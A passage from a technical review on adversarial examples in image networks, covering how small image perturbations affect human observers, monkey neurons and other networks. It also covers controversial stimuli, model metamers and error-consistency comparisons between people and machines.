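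Stevinson and colleagues' results on a toy task favour superposition over the feature account, which attributes vulnerability to fragile patterns in the data. Every part of the input was real evidence for its class, and a wide enough network withstood every attack. Narrow networks were vulnerable because of how they stored this evidence. In the superposition account, the same pattern can therefore be robust in one network and fragile in another.

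But the data matters too, since Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust just by filtering the training pictures. Superposition could still explain this result if the filtered pictures gave the network fewer features to store. Testing that would require measuring the features inside networks trained on the original and filtered pictures.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that the two accounts describe parts of one process. Adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the same dimensions. Elimadi tested this in the 100-feature toy model, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every rarity level he tried, while ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels.

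The design made this outcome likely. A strong feature could reach a value of 6 and a weak one only 0.2, while the attack could shift the input by roughly 1. The attack could therefore easily overwhelm any weak feature, and storing it would have helped the model little. The weak features also did not predict a label, whereas non-robust features in image classifiers must. The experiment shows that the proposed process can happen, but not that it does happen in networks trained on photographs.

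Dropped features might also account for the results of Salvatore and colleagues. They argue that non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation, because the entire set of confidently labelled pictures loses dimensions in robust networks. But a network that no longer responds to many fine patterns would need larger changes to become confident, so its samples would keep less of the starting noise.

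The geometry of error regions is compatible with all of these accounts. It limits how far away errors can be at a given error rate, while fragile or overlapping features could produce the errors. Perturbations that fool only one network, such as those Nakkiran built, do not distinguish between the accounts, because they could exploit either an isolated error region or an arrangement of features that other networks do not share.

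A more decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a trained image network without changing its data or its size. Robust accuracy should rise if superposition is a major cause, but should change little if non-robust features are the main cause, as long as the network keeps using the same fragile patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists this as an open question. It also notes that studies of adversarial training report different changes in the number of stored features, partly because they count features differently.

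## Experiments on people shown images made to fool networks

Researchers long assumed that the small changes that fool networks have no effect on people. Since 2018, several groups have tested this by showing people altered images and recording their answers. Some tested whether people name the wrong object. Some looked for a slight bias, in which people still know what the picture shows but lean towards the attacker's label when they have to choose. Others asked people to predict a network's answer, which a person can do without agreeing with it.

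### Brief glimpses

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so an attack on people has to rely on transfer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) built each perturbation against ten image networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. It also put a blurring step in front of the networks to imitate the loss of sharpness away from the centre of a person's gaze, so that the attack would not rely on detail the eye cannot resolve.

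The photographs came in three groups: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 of 255 levels, which people could notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted visual processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "dog" or "cat". With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so even a small effect from the perturbations becomes measurable.

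The main control was to turn each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern has the same size and texture, but most of its changes fall in the wrong places, so their effects on a network largely cancel, as with random noise. On two networks not used to build the attack, upright perturbations succeeded 57 to 89% of the time, while flipped ones changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

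Most people were also less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones: 22 of 35 in the sessions with dogs and cats, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that overlapped with the original one, published fuller statistics for this experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They put the increase in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

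People may make more errors with the upright perturbation only because it hides features such as a cat's ears, while the flipped one falls on the carpet. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which neither answer was right. For example, they might perturb an aeroplane towards "dog", changing pixel values by up to 40 levels, and show it in a session where the only buttons were "dog" and "cat". Hiding part of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", but people chose the attacker's label significantly more than half the time in all three groups.

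Perturbations may still cause part of the increase in errors by hiding detail in the image. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the dog-and-cat test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. This 4.6-point gap is within the range for brief viewing, so obscured parts of the animal may cause many of the errors. The result also complicates the claim by Elsayed and colleagues that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. Tests in which people choose between two wrong labels are therefore better evidence that people respond to what the perturbation contains.

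### Predicting a machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict how a network will label an image. In most of their experiments, they told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. Each image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The eight online experiments, most with about 200 people each, used five sets of images from earlier attacks on networks.

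The first experiment used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had made, such as a set of red lines that AlexNet labelled "baseball". Participants chose between the network's label and a random label from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and Firestone recognised that people might succeed by matching superficial properties, such as by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob, so in the second experiment they replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel".

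Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate the average rate of agreement, which is much less impressive in several experiments.

| Images and task | Chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | People above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
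| Patterned fooling images, network's label or a random one | 50 | 74.2 | 98 |
| The same images, network's first or second choice | 50 | 61.6 | 91 |
| The same images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 88 |
| The same images, "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2.1 | 10.0 | 90 |
| Fooling images like television static, match one of eight to a label | 12.5 | 29.0 | 81 |
| Altered digits, pick the digit the machine saw | 11.1 | 16.0 | 89 |
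| Photographs with a small noisy patch, two labels | 50 | 73.5 | 87 |
| Objects with an altered surface, shown from three angles, two labels | 50 | 59.6 | 83 |

In the experiments with 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the network on 24 or more images.

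Average agreement of 10% is about five times the rate expected from guessing, but people could reach it by elimination. Someone who rules out 38 of the 48 labels because the colours or shapes are wrong, then guesses among the other ten, will match the network 10% of the time without recognising anything. The detailed responses fit this explanation. The network's label was on average only the ninth or tenth most popular answer, and agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. A few images, such as one labelled as a chain-link fence, raised the average because they did look like the labelled object.

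To test the elimination strategy, Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people ten of the fooling images, each with four labels that shared a visible feature with it. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. The choices for that image were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". On average, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time.

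The researchers picked the competing labels by eye, which limits what can be concluded from the low figure. If an image resembles four objects equally well, people will choose each about a quarter of the time, however strong the resemblance. The experiment shows that the orange curve does not look more like a volcano to people than like the other objects, but they may still think it resembles one. Zhou and Firestone avoided picking labels by eye by comparing the network's first choice with its second. Dujmović and colleagues object that the network had over 99% confidence in its first choice, so its second choice may not be a difficult alternative for a person.

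That confidence is hard to compare with human answers. Zhou and Firestone point out that a network's softmax step can turn a modest preference into near certainty, and a similar calculation on the participants' votes could make people as a group look very confident too.

Images without visible structure give clearer evidence of a difference between people and networks. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment, the images that look like television static often contain a small object near the centre, visible on close inspection. Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images by following the gradients of two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They showed people three of these images alongside real photographs of a category, and asked which of the three matched that category. People did no better than chance, on average or on any single image.

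Dujmović and colleagues also tested 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were hard to rule out, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. An image that transfers reliably between networks therefore does not necessarily transfer to people.

Zhou and Firestone had expected some attacks to produce images that people could not decipher. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda photograph, but suggested that this might be due to the limits of human eyesight rather than differences in how people and networks classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation. The same algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and others that they could not, though the detail appeared equally fine in both. Other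 attacks fool networks with changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or pose.

Even where agreement was high, these experiments do not show that people were fooled. Zhou and Firestone compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be a real one. People can make that distinction, but a classifier has to choose a label either way.

### Choosing between two altered pictures

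People ignore a perturbation mainly because they can answer the question from the rest of the picture. To remove that reason and look for a slight bias, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked questions such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both versions showed the same thing, only the perturbations could bias people towards one of them. The perturbations changed colour values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels and were computed using gradients from six networks.

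| The two versions | People | Choices in the network's direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

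The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that combine all four perturbation sizes and several classes, of which cats are one example. Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the perturbation might only sharpen or blur the cat. The second compares each perturbation with its left-right mirror image, which has identical statistics. Mirroring is stricter than turning the perturbation upside down because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. The unmirrored versions looked more distorted, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

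In the third experiment, people answered both questions about the same pairs, in alternating blocks. Someone who always picked the sharper version would agree with the network on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50%. Sharpness or distortion alone therefore cannot explain a score above 50%. However, the question makes little sense when both pictures show an omelette, so people may have interpreted it in different ways.

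The bias was small but appeared in every class tested, and it generally grew with the size of the perturbation. At the smallest size, 2 levels out of 255, people in the third experiment chose the network's answer 52% of the time. A second network, which was not used to make the perturbations, gave that answer 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined the answer in some trials and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of this second network's.

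People made relatively few errors when they classified a single altered picture, even at 16 levels, and the perturbation biased their answers only slightly. They knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have encouraged some to guess what a machine would say. But to guess correctly, they would still have had to pick up something from the perturbation.

Zhou and Firestone noted that in the earlier experiment with brief glimpses, Elsayed and colleagues built properties of human vision into their attack, including a blurring step. Veerabadran and colleagues used the same kind of step but could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from it. Elsayed and colleagues had also suggested that feedback connections in the brain may protect people who have time to look. However, people still showed a bias with unlimited viewing, which suggests that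 extra time does not completely remove the perturbation's influence. Extra time may mainly give people more evidence about the main object, which then outweighs the perturbation.

### Edges and shape

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked what kind of network produces perturbations that affect people most. They compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, with self-attention networks, which divide the picture into patches and let information pass directly between distant ones. The team trained both kinds on the same data, and the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

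Perturbations made using convolutional networks and those made using self-attention networks both biased people in the intended direction. People chose the intended picture 51.5% of the time with convolutional networks and 52.5% with self-attention networks, a difference that could be due to chance. But when 396 people directly compared two versions of a photograph, both perturbed by up to 16 levels towards the same class, one using each kind of network, they reliably chose the self-attention version more often. The average preference was 0.91 times the standard deviation between people, compared with about 0.2 for the bias at 2 levels in the earlier experiments.

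The self-attention perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow the outlines of objects in the photograph. The self-attention network also relied on shape more often when shown pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, 46.9% of the time against 41.7%. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people preferred its perturbations because human vision depends heavily on shape.

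The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges account for little of the variation between pairs. The self-attention network was also more robust to noise, and the two kinds of network may differ in other ways that affect people's choices. A more direct test would strengthen or weaken the edges in a perturbation without changing its effect on the network.

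Convolutional and self-attention networks both predicted human choices, although self-attention networks resemble the anatomy of the visual system less. The overlap between networks and people therefore probably does not depend on copying that anatomy. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that many perturbations contain real patterns that help predict labels, but it does not show that people use the same patterns in ordinary vision.

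### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and crabs. They used several versions of ResNet-50, some trained ordinarily and others trained adversarially at several ℓ2 budgets. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without the random patterns that Elsayed and colleagues used to interrupt processing, and then chose one of the nine categories.

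With perturbations from a robust network at an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. The 90% and 60% figures are corrected for careless answers. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not work either.

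A budget of 30 is easier to judge as an average change per colour value. The pictures have 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, so the root-mean-square change is

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 levels out of 255. This average is larger than the maximum of 16 levels in the experiments with pairs of pictures. It is also about two and a half times the most that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, since moving every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. Gaziv and colleagues call a budget of 30 small because random noise of that length does not disrupt human recognition and two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart.

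Images made to fool robust networks probably affect people more because these networks rely less on fragile patterns, so an attacker has to alter features that are more likely to matter to people. Still, the changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a separately trained robust network. Images made using a network adversarially trained at a budget of 1 also affected people less than those made using a network trained at 3.

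The attack worked on many kinds of starting picture. Its success rate for a chosen target was 55% on assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% on random noise. But for some targets, the images made from noise were often unconvincing, so a high success rate when people had to choose an answer doesn't necessarily mean that they saw a realistic animal.

The near-zero effect of perturbations made with ordinary networks is compatible with the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found. Their participants compared two versions of one photograph, which made a shift of 2 percentage points measurable across hundreds of people. When people choose between nine animals, they usually answer according to the main object, so a bias that small could easily go unnoticed. Veerabadran and colleagues also built each perturbation against several networks, which improves transfer.

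### Whether a changed answer is an error

Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the label of the original photograph. This rule is standard in research on networks and assumes that the perturbation leaves the subject of the picture unchanged. That assumption is harder to defend in experiments on people, because "bird" may be a reasonable answer if a picture of a dog now contains a visible beak and feathers.

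A limit on ℓ2 length cannot establish whether people are wrong to respond to a altered image, because length is a poor measure of visible content. A limit of 30 lets an attacker shift every colour value in a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels by half the full range. That patch covers only about 2% of the picture, but an attacker could draw a small, recognisable object in it. Random noise of the same length spreads over the whole picture and depicts nothing, so people's ability to ignore the noise does not show that they are wrong to respond to the drawing.

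Gaziv and colleagues found that the disruption hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. If people had chosen the target because they only glimpsed the picture, a longer look should have brought back the original answer. The result makes a simple slip of attention less likely and is what one would expect if the altered picture visibly contains parts of another animal. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and the nine buttons gave people no way to answer "a dog with some features of a bird".

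Elsayed and colleagues used a better standard, counting someone as fooled only if the same picture would look like its original class to a person with unlimited time. They also recognised its limits. An altered image is no longer a photograph of a real scene, so the only evidence about what it shows is what people say it shows. Researchers who want to show that people remain fooled after a long look will need another way to establish the right answer.

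Fazlija and colleagues' definition of unrestricted adversarial examples requires that people still give the picture its original label, which excludes the pictures that changed people's answers. Under that definition, the 90% figure measures how often the attack changed the picture's subject for human viewers instead of producing an adversarial example. The attack would still be scientifically interesting because it finds efficient ways to change what people report seeing, but it would not show that human vision has the same defect as an ordinary network.

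Bartoldson and colleagues found the same ambiguity in CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, one of the smaller perturbation budgets common in tests of networks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) informally reports that CIFAR-100 attacks within that budget that fooled a defended network quite often changed what people perceived in a similar way. If so, some of the answers counted as the network's errors may be ones that people would also give.

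A useful follow-up to Gaziv and colleagues' experiment would let people look at the picture for as long as they like and describe it in their own words. If most described an ordinary dog, their earlier answer of "bird" would have been a mistake. If they described a bird, or a dog with a beak, the attack would have changed the picture's content.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Brain recordings can show whether a perturbation affects visual processing even when a person's or animal's answer stays the same. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a 2019 brain-scanning study by Han and colleagues, which found that early visual areas of the human brain responded differently to adversarial perturbations and to random noise. The brain must register this difference for the perturbations to influence behaviour, but it may register the difference without any change in behaviour.

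Experiments on monkeys have gone further by designing images to produce particular neural responses. For *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), researchers trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. They then used the network to alter pictures, for example to make a human face produce the neural response to a monkey's face. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, both monkeys and people responded as predicted, but the changes were not subtle, and an observer could guess how someone else would classify the pictures.

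In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used much fainter changes in six experiments on three macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten neural sites to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict those responses and used PGD to design perturbations for new photographs. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

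If r(x) is the list of the sites' responses to picture x, the perturbation δ changes the responses by

Δ = r(x + δ) − r(x).

The researchers chose a target direction u, a unit vector whose entries specify how much each site should change relative to the others. The intended effect is Δ · u, and the rest of Δ is a side effect. To increase activity at one site alone, they set u to 1 for that site and 0 for the others. They searched for a δ that maximised the intended effect while limiting the predicted side effects.

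In one experiment on seven neural sites, researchers altered 50 photographs to try to increase activity at three of the sites, targeting each separately. The average increases were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations of each site's normal responses. About 4 standard deviations cover almost the whole normal range. The first site fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second for unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. When the attack targeted one site, activity at the other six usually changed little.

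Four more experiments targeted combinations of up to five sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.5 times the size of the side effects on a single photograph. The direction of the side effects varied between photographs, so averaging over several photographs raised this ratio to about five. The network correctly predicted which directions would be easier to produce but overestimated the size of the changes. It also predicted that no fixed perturbation would work across photographs, whereas universal perturbations can fool image classifiers.

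As with human answers, the success of these attacks appears to depend partly on adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites work by Prince and colleagues (2026) that achieved stronger control of neurons with robust networks than with ordinary ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) suggests the same for models fitted to human brain scans, although it treats the effect of such perturbations on real brain responses as unknown. Control can succeed when a network and a brain share only some sensitivities, even if the network does not categorize pictures as people do. Robust networks still disagree with people on images designed to make two networks disagree.

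Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues also did not test whether their perturbations changed what the monkeys saw. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, based on looking at the pictures. They suggest that many patterns of activity in the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same perception. If so, a site could respond far outside its normal range while the animal saw nothing unusual. To test this, researchers would need to record from the same sites while the monkeys classify the altered photographs.

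## Images on which networks and people disagree

Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations built against robust networks can change what people report seeing. This does not show that robust networks and people have the same category boundaries, because an attack can transfer from a network to a person even if the two rely on only some of the same features.

Suppose a person and a network each choose between "bird" and "dog" by adding up two cues, shape and texture. Positive values favour "bird" and negative values favour "dog". The person's score is 3 × shape + texture, and the network's is shape + 3 × texture. An ordinary dog has −1 on both cues, so both score it −4. An attacker who follows the network's gradient raises texture three times as fast as shape. The network's answer changes at a perturbation length of 1.26 and the person's at 2.11, so a large enough attack works on both.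 A picture with a bird's shape (+1) and a dog's texture (−1) scores +2 for the person, who answers "bird", and −2 for the network, which answers "dog". Following the gradient from the ordinary dog never produces this picture, so a researcher has to search for it.

Ordinary test photographs may not reveal that a network and a person rely on different features. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network could be as accurate as a person on such photographs, even though people cannot see the feature it uses.

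### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models give different confident answers. No human answer can agree with both, so every such image is evidence against at least one of them. If model A should report class a and model B class b, the basic score for an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

The score is high only if both models are confident. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score upwards. Golan and colleagues' models could assign an image several classes or none, so their full score also requires A to reject b and B to reject a. They kept images that scored at least 0.75.

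An adversarial input is a special case of a controversial stimulus, in which a model's label differs from the correct label instead of from another model's. A search for controversial stimuli does not have to assume that the correct label stays the same within a perturbation budget, because people can judge the images afterward.

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image was usually a meaningless pattern that supported neither classifier's answer. Training one classifier on pictures without digits did not prevent this. When one model had learned what each digit looks like, the image usually showed a recognisable digit, which was the one that model reported.

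Analysis by Synthesis, the model that best predicted people's ratings, learns a separate model of each digit's appearance and compares the picture's likelihood under each one. A Bayesian observer would classify digits in much the same way if all ten were equally common.

In a second experiment, 60 people judged CIFAR-10 photographs and images on which seven CIFAR-10 models disagreed. JEM-20, a hybrid that learns both to label pictures and to estimate how probable a picture is, predicted people's judgments best. An ordinary network with the same architecture did worse, so architecture does not explain the difference. But JEM-20 also adjusts its input towards more probable pictures before classifying it, so its training may not be the only cause. Adversarially trained networks came second overall, and they did not differ significantly from JEM-20 on just the images that the models disagreed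 on.

No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On ordinary pictures, other models beat the ones that did best overall. Standard classifiers beat Analysis by Synthesis on digits, and a network first trained on ImageNet beat JEM-20 on photographs.

Starting the search from noise may favour models that estimate how probable pictures are, since it partly tests whether a model can recognise that a picture shows nothing. Analysis by Synthesis kept its advantage when the search started from real digits, so the starting point does not fully explain its advantage.

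### Robust networks set against each other

When Golan and colleagues generated images on which robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* instead searches the outputs of an image generator, so that every image contains something like an object. It compares four ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two that use self-attention (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

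The researchers used eight classes, including lions, golden retrievers, race cars and container ships. For each of the six pairs of networks and each ordered pair of classes, they searched for images that maximised

log p_A(a | x) + log p_B(b | x)

and kept three. With 56 ordered pairs of classes, this gave 1,008 images. On every image, each network preferred its own target class to the other network's.

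Sixty people each judged 168 of the images with no time limit. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images built against it | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0 to 86.8 |
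| Each of the four networks, on images built against the other three | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 67.3 on average |
| One other person, on all images | 81.3 on average |

The four networks' success rates were 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%. They had to average 50%, because a person who chooses between two networks' labels agrees with exactly one of the networks. Even two networks that matched people on 99% of all pictures would average 50% on pictures chosen because the networks disagree, so this average does not show that the networks match people poorly.

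The experiment could have detected a network whose preferences matched people's. The researchers simulated people who shared one network's preferences, with a realistic amount of variation between answers. That network predicted 85.5 to 87.9% of choices on images built to set it against another network, while the other three would have averaged about 38% on theirs. In the real data, the most uneven split between two networks was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none differed significantly from an even split. The experiment therefore gives no sign that any of the four has boundaries close to people's.

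Agreement also stayed near 50% on images that all ten people labelled alike and on answers that people called certain. The same arithmetic applies to these subsets, so the results show that no network stood out even on the clearest images, but not that the networks as a group did badly on them.

A measure that also takes confidence into account showed a weak match for the two convolutional networks. On its scale from −1 to 1, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10. The scores of the two self-attention networks did not differ significantly from zero.

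The 17 other networks provide better evidence of a general difference, because the search did not use them or force their average to be 50%. They agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a single alternative to the human categories.

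The size of this gap depends on how the researchers chose the images. They looked for pictures on which two robust networks disagree, but not for pictures on which people disagree. A picture chosen this way probably lies near the decision boundaries of other robust networks too. The gap could be smaller on ordinary photographs, and it might reverse on images chosen to make people disagree. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can easily target an individual person in the same way.

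More robust networks did not match people better. Agreement with people had correlations between −0.31 and 0.15 with the networks' size, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD. But with only 17 networks, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

Adversarial inputs exploit changes that affect a network but hardly affect people. A network can also fail to respond to changes that people find obvious. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such failures in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They used model metamers, which are different images that produce nearly the same activity in a network. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that people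 see as the same colour.

To make a metamer of a photograph x, the researchers start from noise and adjust a new image x′ until it matches the photograph at a chosen layer k:

min over x′ of ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖

Here fₖ is the layer's activity. Later layers depend on that activity, so they also respond almost identically, and the network gives both images the same label. If people can ignore everything that the network ignores, they should name the same object in both.

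People choosing from 16 categories could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Two speech networks gave similar results with sounds. Neither training without labels nor training on the repainted photographs that make networks rely more on shape solved the problem.

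Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of robust networks less well than natural photographs.

Among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable to people. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 image networks, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. People were much better at recognising metamers from the version that blurs its internal activity before reducing the resolution. Adversarial training must therefore affect metamers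 in some way other than by making networks more robust.

When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of what each network discards is therefore specific to that network. The four robust networks showed a similar pattern with controversial stimuli, since each predicted people's responses better on images built against the others.

A metamer matches the original as closely as possible at the chosen layer. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead moved an image as far as possible from a reference picture at one layer, while trying to preserve the response of an output unit, such as the one for "cup". They asked 25 people to sort the resulting images into 12 categories. Images from a robust ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ2 budget, were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This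 advantage shrank when the distance was maximised at deeper layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier.

In a preliminary test on the robust network, the unit's response fell by 34% on average, so the images were only approximately equivalent to the reference for that network. The decline in recognisability with depth may also depend on the type of adversarial training. Images from an ℓ∞-trained network remained just as recognisable with depth or became more so, although this was tested on other networks rather than on people.

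### Decisions decoded from monkey visual cortex

Two observers can give the same answers for different reasons, or different answers because one is more biased towards a label. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) compare the strength of the evidence behind each answer instead of the answers themselves.

For a choice such as cars against planes, the researchers find the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two classes. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, and images near the boundary between the classes are the ambiguous ones. The researchers do the same with recordings from a monkey's brain, then correlate the two sets of positions within each class. If they correlated across both classes, any two accurate observers would appear to agree, because both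 would place most cars on one side and most planes on the other. The decision-variable correlation is the average of the within-class correlations over all pairs of classes. It is corrected for noise, which the researchers estimate by splitting the brain's neurons and the network's units into halves.

The study used existing recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. The recordings came from two high-level visual areas, the inferior temporal cortex and V4.

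| Observers compared | Decision-variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets and the monkeys | 0.24 |
| The adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to each other but no more similar to the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70.

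The value of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, with about 100 recorded neurons each, so it is a rough guide to how much monkeys differ. The monkeys viewed the images passively and made no choices, so their "decisions" are what a linear classifier could decode from the recorded neurons.

The controversial stimuli were designed to make robust networks disagree, which would hide similarities that appear on other images. This could explain why robust networks had 67.2% agreement on those stimuli despite their high similarity. Qian and colleagues also note that the networks most similar to each other had similar adversarial training.

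The low match between networks and monkeys is compatible with the successful attempts to steer monkey neurons. A network can contain the information needed to predict a neuron's response but weight that information differently when it distinguishes cars from planes.

### Errors after very short glimpses

The differences may arise because networks resemble only the first pass of activity through the visual system. People's answers might diverge from the networks' later, as feedback and memory influence them. If so, people and networks should make more similar errors when people have very little time.

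Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested this using error consistency, which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracy. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of images by chance. If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5.

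Participants saw pictures from eight categories for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds. A noise pattern followed, and they had to tap an answer within 800 milliseconds after the picture disappeared. The researchers compared the participants' errors with those of ten networks, none of them adversarially trained. They used blurred or noisy photographs for the main comparison because the networks made too few mistakes on clear ones.

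Consistency between people and networks rose as people had longer to look, but never exceeded about 0.4, the level known from earlier work. After 17 milliseconds, people were already more consistent with each other than with networks. Klein and colleagues conclude that the differences between people and networks arise early in visual processing.

The measure may account for part of this result, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. People were right about 40% of the time after 17 milliseconds. If a network is right 80% of the time, κ can be at most 0.29, even if the network gets right every image that the person does. This limit affects comparisons between people less, because their accuracies are similar. Qian and colleagues also found that differences in accuracy and shared biases towards certain labels can distort error consistency. The experiment does not support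 the idea that feedback causes the differences, but it cannot rule it out, because Klein and colleagues estimate that up to 200 milliseconds remained for feedback before people responded.

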